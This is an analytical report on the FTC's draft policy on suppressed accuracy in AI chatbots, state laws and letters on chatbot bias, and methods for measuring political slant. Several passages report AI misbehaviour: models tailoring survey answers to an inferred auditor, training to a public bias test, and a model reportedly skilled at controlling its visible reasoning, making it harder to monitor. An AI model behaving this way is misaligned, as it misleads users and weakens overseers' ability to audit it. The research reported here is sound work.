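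The draft contains little evidence that any company has done this. Its main factual support is a single Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026). Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, accepts several parts of the draft, including the point about motive. He notes that the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims and suggests that the agency hold itself to a comparable standard.

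### The claim that users rarely check

To support the second step, the FTC writes that consumers accept AI answers "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time". It cites a Forbes column headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". The column describes a study that Anthropic (2026) published in February.

Anthropic took 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January, all with several exchanges, and had a model judge whether each contained any of 11 habits of careful use. One habit, checking facts and claims that matter, appeared in 8.7% of the conversations, or about 855, according to *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's submission (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026).

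The 8.7% is a share of conversations, but Forbes described the remainder as a share of users, and the FTC treated it as a measure of how often people accept what they read. Anthropic could see only what happened in the chat, so it would have counted a voter who asked Claude about Party B's tax plan and then opened a newspaper in another tab as not checking. It would have counted someone who asked for a birthday poem the same way, even though there was nothing to check. Anthropic warns that users may check claims against their own knowledge without typing anything, and that its sample probably leans towards early adopters.

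The sample left out chats with a single question and answer, which may help the FTC's argument. Users who refined their requests over several turns also questioned Claude's answers more, so visible checking may be even rarer in quick chats. The FTC is probably right that most people take most answers on trust, although this study cannot provide a figure.

Even a correct number would not show what users believe about a chatbot's training because, as Sayyed points out, people who rely on an answer may still expect the company to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. To show what users believe, the FTC would have to ask them, and its draft cites no survey that did.

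### What a company would have to disclose

Under the draft, a company may pursue objectives other than accuracy if it discloses them to users "repeatedly, clearly, and conspicuously", as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) describes the standard. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. According to the advertising trade outlet PPC Land (2026), a notice that users see once and that later appears only in the small print probably would not be either. The further the design departs from what people would otherwise expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be.

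This is stricter than the buying rule's exception for "readily accessible" judgments. Presumably, most people who use Claude have never read its published system prompt, so publishing it does little to change what they expect.

The draft gives no model wording. It would presumably be enough to put a permanent line beside the text box telling users that the chatbot gives less weight to certain arguments about tax. But a company may believe the same design improves its answers. Szóka and colleagues object that the FTC would be making such a company disparage its own product on a disputed question, and they doubt that the Constitution allows this.

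### The conflict with Colorado's law

The FTC also uses its theory against a Colorado law. The state's original AI Act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and xAI challenged it in federal court on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and on 27 April the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. Colorado then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PPC Land reports that the FTC acknowledges the revision in a footnote but sees "many of the same concerns" in the new text.

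The FTC reasons that a developer may quietly change accurate outputs if it could be liable when its customers' decisions harm one group more than another. Suppose a program scores job applicants on how long they are likely to stay, and women score lower on average. The developer raises women's scores to avoid a discrimination claim but still advertises the scores as plain predictions. The employer has bought something different from what the developer promised. Because a state cannot order a company to break federal law, the FTC concludes that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, Colorado's law "to the extent it conflicts".

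But the developer could also tell the employer about the adjustment. The FTC holds that adequate disclosure can prevent a practice from being deceptive, so a company could obey both Colorado's law and Section 5, as Sayyed argues. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because it doesn't rely on any premise the FTC rejects.

The new law is also narrower than the draft implies. According to the digital-rights groups' joint submission, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), it covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care, and excludes systems not intended for such uses. It divides fault between developers and their customers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. A chatbot that answers a voter's question about tax plans would normally fall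 outside it.

The FTC's best reply is that liability can push companies to alter outputs even when a statute does not mention accuracy, and that a company that hides the change cannot use state law as a defense. Sayyed accepts the second point and recommends that the FTC keep the sentence that makes it and delete the rest of its preemption argument.

### Whether the statement has any force

A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads the law. It creates no duties, and a court would decide for itself what Section 5 means. Public Knowledge and its co-signers cite the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms. The commission adopted a policy statement on internet principles in 2005 and tried to enforce it against the cable company Comcast three years later. In 2010 an appeals court wrote that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy"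 and threw out the commission's order against Comcast.

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date at the end of August. The draft names no company as a target. The AI cases it cites are based on more ordinary claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Ferguson made a related argument about a company's promises in a letter to Apple about its news app.

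The draft could still change what companies do. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, so a cautious one might adjust its chatbot to avoid attracting attention. Supporters may see that as a benefit. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue because Americans increasingly get their information through these systems.

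### Objections in the public comments

Under its 1983 policy, the FTC can establish an implied claim from the advertisement itself, if the meaning is clear enough, or from outside evidence such as surveys and consumer testimony. Szóka and colleagues argue that the draft statement does neither properly. It derives one promise for the whole industry from phrases in different companies' blog posts and product pages. Many of these phrases are also puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that nobody can prove false. For example, "truth-seeking" is hard to measure.

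There is a precedent from 2004, when activists asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the chairman at the time, declined because the agency could not judge the slogan "without evaluating the content of the news at issue".

The FTC could answer that it need not judge the content if it compares what a company says about its model with the instructions it gives the model. A case that Szóka and colleagues cite against the draft supports this answer. The FTC sued a publisher over a book on diabetes, and in 2020 a federal court declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound but found two statements in the advertising actionable. One was that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", when part of the book was entirely about diet. The FTC could similarly check an advertisement that said "we never instruct our model to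 favour a party" against the system prompt and the guidelines for raters, without deciding which tax plan was better. This answer works only for specific claims, though, and most of the phrases quoted in the draft are too vague.

Szóka and colleagues also think that consumers can protect themselves by putting the same question to several chatbots. That would show that the answers differ but not why. Sayyed, who is otherwise sympathetic to the argument from competition, concedes that alternatives are not enough when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

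The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejects the idea that work against discrimination makes AI outputs less accurate. Its *AI Policy Statement* (2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would bring the recommendations closer to what an employer wants to know. The ACLU also argues that choosing whom to hire or house is conduct, which states may regulate, and that users may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey the law.

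The FTC's best answer is that the LinkedIn example shows a correction that improved accuracy, while its own concern is with corrections that reduce it. Both kinds of correction exist. If a group really differs on what a program predicts, evening out the scores makes the prediction less accurate, and a buyer may want to know. The ACLU's evidence on expectations also has a weakness. It cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults said AI should treat people fairly, but that doesn't show what people assume a given product does. Neither side has asked American users what they assume.

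Public Knowledge and its co-signers say the FTC assumes that a model starts out accurate and developers then distort it. Every usable chatbot depends on choices made in post-training, so there is no undistorted version to compare it with. The groups also warn that a future commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate or vaccines.

The FTC can reply that deception law applies even without a neutral model. A seller may blend orange juice in many ways but may not add sugar and print "no added sugar" on the carton. The reply is sound for specific claims like that one, but the draft goes further by treating "the best output possible" as the promise. No one can say what the best output would have been for a question about a marriage or a contested historical event.

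The three groups suggest instead requiring companies to disclose facts that already exist, such as the system prompt. The FTC would learn more from these than from a company's description of its own ideology. But the system prompt would not reveal instructions to raters or choices of training text, so a company whose prompt shows no slant could still have steered its model in post-training.

The groups also doubt that the FTC would apply its theory evenly. Grok has brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and has praised Musk extravagantly, yet the groups know of no FTC action against xAI. The FTC could reply that it quotes xAI's marketing alongside that of its rivals, so xAI has received the same warning they have. That reply is less convincing because none of the draft's examples describes steering to the right.

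**Conservative and free-market critics.** The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of differing state laws and counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills across the country. But its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) says the draft risks "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Szóka and colleagues quote President Reagan, who in 1987 vetoed a bill to write into law the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover opposing views. The FTC could reasonably reply that its draft would let a company keep any slant it openly declared, whereas the doctrine applied even to broadcasters that were open about theirs.

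Sayyed argues that the FTC is inconsistent. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her goal just as much as an answer that reflects a hidden commitment to equity, but the FTC exempts some refusals without explaining why. It could say that people expect a chatbot to refuse certain things, which may well be true and which a survey could establish. Without a survey, the FTC is relying on its own sense of which objectives would surprise people, and it admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

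### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

Missouri had tried a simpler version of the theory a year earlier. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots (Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Meta AI) had given deeply misleading answers that ranked Trump last. The technology news site The Verge reported that the other two, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, had apparently ranked him first.

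Missouri's consumer-protection law, the Merchandising Practices Act, bans deception and the concealment of material facts in selling or advertising goods and services. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a distorted answer misleads users. He also suggested that companies that manipulate answers could lose their federal immunity for content that other people post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which provides that immunity, does not require political neutrality, and it is doubtful whether it covers text that a company's own chatbot writes.

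Bailey pointed out that Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. An answer that left these out would give a poor account of Trump's record. But his critics would point to his 2022 dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and the ranking depends on how much weight each fact gets. That makes it closer to a matter of opinion than to the straightforward historical question Bailey called it, and consumer law is poorly suited to proving an opinion false.

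The blog Techdirt noticed that, according to the website post on which Bailey relied, Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents at all. If the post was right, Bailey had demanded that Microsoft explain an answer Copilot had not given, unless it had ranked the presidents for someone else.

Bailey asked the companies for internal documents on suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a curated response. The request was so broad that it could have covered much of their documentation on model training. He left office that September to become co-deputy director of the FBI, without having sued any of the four companies over the rankings.

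### The evidence a deception case would need

An enforcer could improve on Bailey's approach by first saving the whole conversation, along with the date and the account. A screenshot of a ranking leaves out what the user typed earlier, and an earlier message such as "be as critical of Trump as you can" would change what the ranking means. With a full record, Microsoft could have looked for the exchange in its logs, and the dispute over Copilot might have been resolved quickly.

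Besides the language and the means of access, the investigator needs to note any custom instructions or stored memories, and whether the chatbot searched the web. If it did, the file should include the pages it fetched, because a ranking copied from a hostile opinion column is evidence more about the search than about the model.

The model version is the easiest item to lose. A lawsuit can take years, and by the time a court wanted to repeat the test, the chatbot that ranked the presidents might no longer exist under the same name. An enforcer would therefore have to ask the company early to preserve the model, instructions and settings in use on the date in question.

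A single ranking is also weak evidence of how the chatbot usually answers. Even if it put Trump last in 80 of 100 fresh conversations, the investigator would still want to ask about other subjects and to reverse the wording from "best to worst" to "worst to best", in case the order affects the result. How many runs are enough depends on the statistics of political testing, but the website's post reported on only one question.

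Even 100 consistent rankings would not prove intent. Raters' views or the balance of the training text could produce the same pattern as a deliberate instruction, and an enforcer could identify the cause only from the company's records. The most useful records would be earlier versions of the system prompt, the guidelines for raters, decisions on which text to exclude, and any internal test that revealed the slant, along with what managers did about it. In May 2025, xAI attributed Grok's remarks about South Africa to an unauthorised change in its system prompt. An enforcer with that prompt would have proof that someone steered the answers, although the company could still argue that it never approved the change.

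Finally, the enforcer has to produce the advertisement, show what consumers understood it to promise, and show that the truth would have affected their choices. The FTC can collect much of this before accusing anyone, because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions. It used that power in September 2025 to question seven companies about chatbots and child safety. Sayyed recommends using it again to find out what AI companies promise, what their customers expect and whether the hidden steering takes place.

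## Tests of political slant in chatbots

To enforce any of these rules, an agency, auditor or court would need many answers from the same chatbot and a way to score them. Researchers and companies have mostly used four methods. They give the chatbot a political questionnaire, make matched requests from opposing political sides, have another model grade its open-ended answers, or ask people of different parties to rate them. In most of these tests, chatbots lean left by American standards, but the results differ on how far they lean and which companies' chatbots lean most.

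### Political questionnaires

The earliest studies of ChatGPT's political slant used quizzes written for people. Many used the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Users must agree or disagree with each one, and the site places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT tended to score as left-wing and libertarian.

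In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that such results depended heavily on how the tester asked. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had told the model that it must pick an option. Without that instruction, the four OpenAI models they tested gave a combined total of one valid answer in 248 attempts. The models usually replied that they had no personal opinions, and often set out both sides, so a test that forces a choice measures something the chatbot would not normally do.

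The forced answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position on the chart moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them when asked for a blog post or opinion piece.

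Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent, but chatbots still sometimes refuse to answer quizzes. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which covers seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Quizzes have no score for a refusal, even though refusing to take sides is one meaning of neutrality. Voting-advice tests, in which the tester poses as a voter and records which party the chatbot recommends, are at least closer to how people use chatbots.

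### Matched requests from opposing sides

A paired-prompt test doesn't require the chatbot to have an opinion. The best-known public version is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One pair was about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The requests included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

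Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal.

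The comparison was not quite like for like, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The lack of one may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini also ran without one and came first.

Most of the prompts test whether a model argues equally well for both sides on request. A chatbot could do that and still recommend Party A whenever a voter asked which tax plan was better. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask for an opinion, but the headline score averages them with all the others, so a consistent preference in those answers might barely affect it.

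*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models in use in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It compared 12,318 pairs of texts in 16 languages, and the grader judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The grader rated at least 82% of pairs even-handed on most topics, but only 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, the text in favour of the policy got the better treatment 11.5 times as often as the text against it. Supporting the policy isn't always the left-wing position, but it usually is on those three topics. All 11 models showed the same pattern, so an agency could not avoid it by switching supplier.

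### Free answers graded by a model

OpenAI tests single answers to questions it wrote, five for each of about 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. On the US border, the neutral question is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angry conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and declining to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

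A score of 0.1 is hard for a voter to interpret, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses aren't about politics. If one response in 500 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 5% of the political answers were biased. OpenAI left web search out of the test, so the result doesn't cover slant from the news outlets a chatbot cites.

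The Washington Post used a simpler method in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*). It put 30 political questions to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter mark whether the answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%.

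A Manhattan Institute report scored free text in two other ways. It compared the language of AI systems with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and it had a leading model label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Some tests mix slant with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the research company Forum AI found problems with accuracy, bias or source selection in 90% of election answers from four chatbots. An enforcer could not use that figure in a bias case, because it counts wrong dates as well as partisan arguments.

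### Ratings by people of different parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The Post later used these questions.

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of slant because they are harder to attribute to suspicion of Silicon Valley. In one answer that readers rated as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

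Ratings of this kind measure what users notice, which is what a consumer-protection case would depend on. They are less useful for finding what users miss, such as a strong argument that the chatbot omitted and the reader has never heard. Hall also accepts that people may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong but neutral-sounding one as fair. Surveys on this scale cost too much to repeat every time a company changes its model.

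The verdict on a company can change completely with the method:

| Company | Even-handedness score (Anthropic, 2025) | Slant perceived by Americans (Harrison, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (The Decoder, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | Strongest to the left | 80% |
| xAI | 96% | Second-strongest to the left | 40% |
| Google | 97% | About neutral | 7% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | About neutral | 70% |

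Some of the differences must come from changes in the models between tests. But Grok 4 did almost as well as Gemini when Anthropic asked for arguments on both sides, even though Americans had rated xAI's models among the most slanted. Both results can be right if Grok argues well for either side on request but leans left when the prompt doesn't specify a side.

### How many pairs a verdict needs

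Suppose a law allows a chatbot to treat no more than 2% of prompt pairs unevenly. A regulator tests 100 pairs and finds 3 uneven. The observed rate is 3%, but another 100 pairs might have produced 1 or 6, so the regulator needs the range of true rates that are consistent with the result.

The standard exact method finds the two ends of a 95% interval separately. If X is the number of uneven pairs in 100 and p is the true rate, the ends are the values of p that satisfy

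P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025 for the lower end, and P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025 for the upper end.

The interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. The legal limit of 2% is well inside it, so neither the regulator nor the company can prove whether the company complied, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that must demonstrate compliance before selling to an agency would fail, while one facing a penalty would probably avoid it.

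Testing more pairs narrows the interval, but the number needed rises quickly. With 30 uneven pairs in 1,000, the interval runs from just over 2% to about 4.3%, which is barely enough to show a breach. With 10 in 1,000, it runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which shows that the company complied. Even with no uneven pairs, a test would need 183 pairs to bring the upper end below 2%.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a regulator writes ten pairs on each of ten topics, and the chatbot handles abortion badly, several uneven results may come from that one problem. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover only 150 topics, so they probably provide less information than 1,350 unrelated pairs would.

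Repeating the same question does not solve this. Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where each model's supposedly neutral texts fell between the texts it wrote for and against a policy. About 88% of the variation was between differently worded prompts for the same model, language and topic. This variation was no smaller when they set the models' randomness to zero, so a tester learns more from asking ten versions of a question than from asking one version ten times.

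The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. Part of this difference may come from the study's particular translations. Still, a regulator that tested only in English in a multilingual country would miss much of what citizens there read.

### How the choice of topics, grader and midpoint changes the result

A critic's blog post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeats the Post's experiment with GPT-5.5. Under the original instructions, the share of answers containing only left-leaning arguments was similar to the newspaper's 80%. It fell to 62% without the 30-word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions, which also asked for ninth-grade language.

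The critic then dropped questions where few Republicans hold the position the Post had counted as right-leaning, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Only 15.8% of the remaining answers were one-sided to the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes reduced the figure from 38% to zero.

Dropping those questions seems fair, since opposing wars of conquest doesn't mean a chatbot favors the Democrats. But the critic also scored the remaining answers more strictly. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, usually while also discussing arguments from the right. Claude's figure was 29.5%. The same ChatGPT answers can therefore produce a headline figure of 16% or 73%, depending on whether merely mentioning the other side counts as balance.

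When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs to three grading models from different developers, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. If the law allowed at most 10% uneven pairs, the same texts could pass or fail depending on the grader. The results from all three graders matched on which topics were worst and which side the tested models favoured, so these findings are more reliable than the overall rate.

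Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. This suggests the models grade consistently, but models trained on similar text could share the same blind spot. And if graders disagree on 8% of pairs, their grades can't establish whether a chatbot is above or below 2%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer politely said that the issue was complex and nothing more.

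Some evidence suggests that models misjudge slant in one direction. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised far-left content 19.2% of the time but far-right content only 2.0% of the time. A grader with this habit might exaggerate the left slant of a balanced answer, although labelling an article is a different task from comparing two essays. Hall told Harrison that AI cannot yet accurately predict how users will perceive an answer. This is a reason to check any automated grader against the judgments of people from both parties.

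Every test of political slant needs a midpoint that counts as neutral, and someone has to choose it. The makers of the Political Compass built their midpoint into the quiz. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec, so its score partly measures how well a chatbot follows company policy. A midpoint between Democrats and Republicans has a clearer meaning, but it shifts when either party changes its positions, and it suits few other countries. The critic of the Post's test notes that conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept public healthcare systems that count as left-wing in the US.

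An average can also look moderate when the individual answers are extreme. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with US legislators, judges and voters. It finds that the models' overall lean is small because their extreme views on different topics cancel out. A chatbot whose answers supported abolishing both income tax and private schools might score as a centrist, and a regulator that published only the average would not reveal those extreme answers.

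### Training to the test, and chatbots that adapt to the tester

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could check and improve them, but any company can also train on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which researchers generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the categories and task types in Anthropic's test. They trained a small Llama model on answers written from four political viewpoints, each with a label describing its viewpoint, and planned to ask the trained model for an "UNBIASED" answer. Their measure of success was Anthropic's method.

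Using an evaluation for training as well as testing is legitimate, and OpenAI likewise says it built its evaluation for both purposes. If training on 150 topics makes a chatbot fairer on all topics, the public benefits. The risk is that the chatbot learns to write matching essays about abortion and gun control but remains slanted on topics that no test covers, such as a local planning dispute. A score on the training topics cannot show which has happened.

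GSA's drafts would have let the government keep its questions secret. A compromise would be to publish the phrases used to build the questions but withhold the chosen questions until after the test. The method used by Amayuelas and colleagues would suit this. They combined interchangeable phrases into 125 possible requests for each side of a topic and drew ten at random. A company could train its chatbot on every combination, but that would at least cover a broader range of requests than training on a fixed list.

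A chatbot's answers to a political test may also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared the survey answers of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%, though it had less room to rise than to fall.

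When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely person behind an unlabelled question, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, the models also identified the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted. These self-reports may be wrong, but the effect of the added sentence doesn't depend on them. Part of the left slant in these surveys may come from models adapting their answers to an assumed academic questioner.

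If so, a regulator needs prompts that look like ordinary use. Checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test may become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

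**Personalised answers.** The same experiment raises a problem with the federal buying rule's exception for judgments that the user has prompted. A user who mentions being a Republican, or told the chatbot so last month, has not clearly asked for different answers on tax. Schaul recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that personalisation was the solution, since people mean different things by "neutral". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and standing instructions, and says these controls leave the facts unchanged.

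A rule that chatbots may adapt their tone to a user's politics, but not their facts, is workable if a regulator checks it. A tester could ask the same question about tax plans from accounts with different political histories and compare the figures in the answers, ignoring differences in tone. A chatbot that tells each party's supporters that their own party's plan adds nothing to the debt would look balanced on average, but it would mislead the supporters of any plan that does add to the debt.

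**Model updates.** Anthropic tests for bias before each launch, but those tests can't cover instructions it adds later, as it did for Opus 5 in autumn 2026. Repeating the test after every change is expensive if the result has to be firm. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in uneven pairs from 3% to 5%, a regulator would need roughly 1,500 pairs before the change and 1,500 after it. Companies can also dispute results they cannot repeat, as OpenAI did with the Post's findings.

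### When the evidence favours one side

Some of what these tests count as slant may be accuracy. The critic of the Post's test gives tariffs as an example. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, but a chatbot that repeats it now appears to oppose a Republican president. The critic also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models (programs that score answers during post-training) solely to favour truthful statements. The models still tended to develop a modest left lean.

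Conservatives can reply that the experts and journals that define the evidence lean left themselves, and that the explanation accounts for only part of the test results. No study can establish whether the state should execute murderers, yet the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Hall told Schaul that most political questions likewise require people to start from facts and then add their values.

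Paired prompts work poorly for questions of fact. A tester might ask for two matching essays, each arguing that one party's tax plan will not add to the debt. If the evidence supports that claim only for Party A's plan, an honest chatbot writes a weaker essay for Party B, and the grader marks the pair as uneven. The chatbot could pass by inventing support for Party B or omitting some of the support for Party A, but either would conflict with the truth-seeking principle in the federal buying rule.

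The uneven results on climate change that Amayuelas and colleagues report may include cases like this. Their grader checked whether the model helped both sides equally, but not whether the arguments were true. A regulator could score answers to factual questions against agreed evidence and test only value questions for equal treatment, though people would still dispute which facts are settled.

### Reducing slant, and what it costs

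The easiest way to reduce political slant is to instruct the model to be neutral. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this, raters found the new answers less biased, of higher quality and more trustworthy. Anthropic has put similar guidance in Claude's system prompt and reports that it can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Such instructions are also easy to remove, and businesses that use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own political views, within Anthropic's usage rules.

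During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for showing certain character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored lower than its predecessors on all five of the company's measures of bias. Neither company has isolated the effect of its training, since a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

The results so far suggest that a chatbot can be even-handed without refusing more political requests. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness with almost no refusals, while Llama 4 had the lowest score and the highest refusal rate, 9%. Some grading rules, however, reward refusals. Under the rule Amayuelas and colleagues used, a pair of requests counts as even-handed if the chatbot declines both, so a chatbot that declined every political request would score 100%. A regulator should therefore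 publish the refusal rate beside the score.

Refusals can also be a form of slant. In the same study, models declined to argue against a policy 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for one, mostly because of three of the 11 models. *Poli-Bias* (2026) examines how models treat different countries in international conflicts. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected a scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Refusals to criticise a country's rulers raise a further problem because a government may be demanding them.

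It is harder to determine how much balance reduces accuracy. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, was also the only one to offer an argument for conquering territory, which was that it could strengthen the US economy. A student preparing for a debate might want that argument, but other readers could conclude from it that the idea is respectable. Hall warns that some facts or principles may need to take priority over appearing unbiased. His team's ratings did not measure whether the neutral answers were more or less accurate than the originals. The team plans to test questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that readers may see bias in a chatbot that simply states those facts.

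## Voting advice: the Dutch regulator's test and Brazil's election rule

Some election rules cover only chatbot answers that tell a voter whom to choose. They are narrower than a requirement of political neutrality, which would also cover what a chatbot writes about tariffs or the death penalty. Anyone can see whether an answer names a party. If the voter has first described her opinions, a tester can also check whether that party matches them.

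### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority ran this check shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It built 1,500 fictitious voter profiles from the parties' own positions. It then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral for the three parties that best matched each profile, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites where voters respond to policy statements and see which parties share their views.

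The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The parties were the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Right-wing profiles tended to be matched with the PVV and left-wing profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA.

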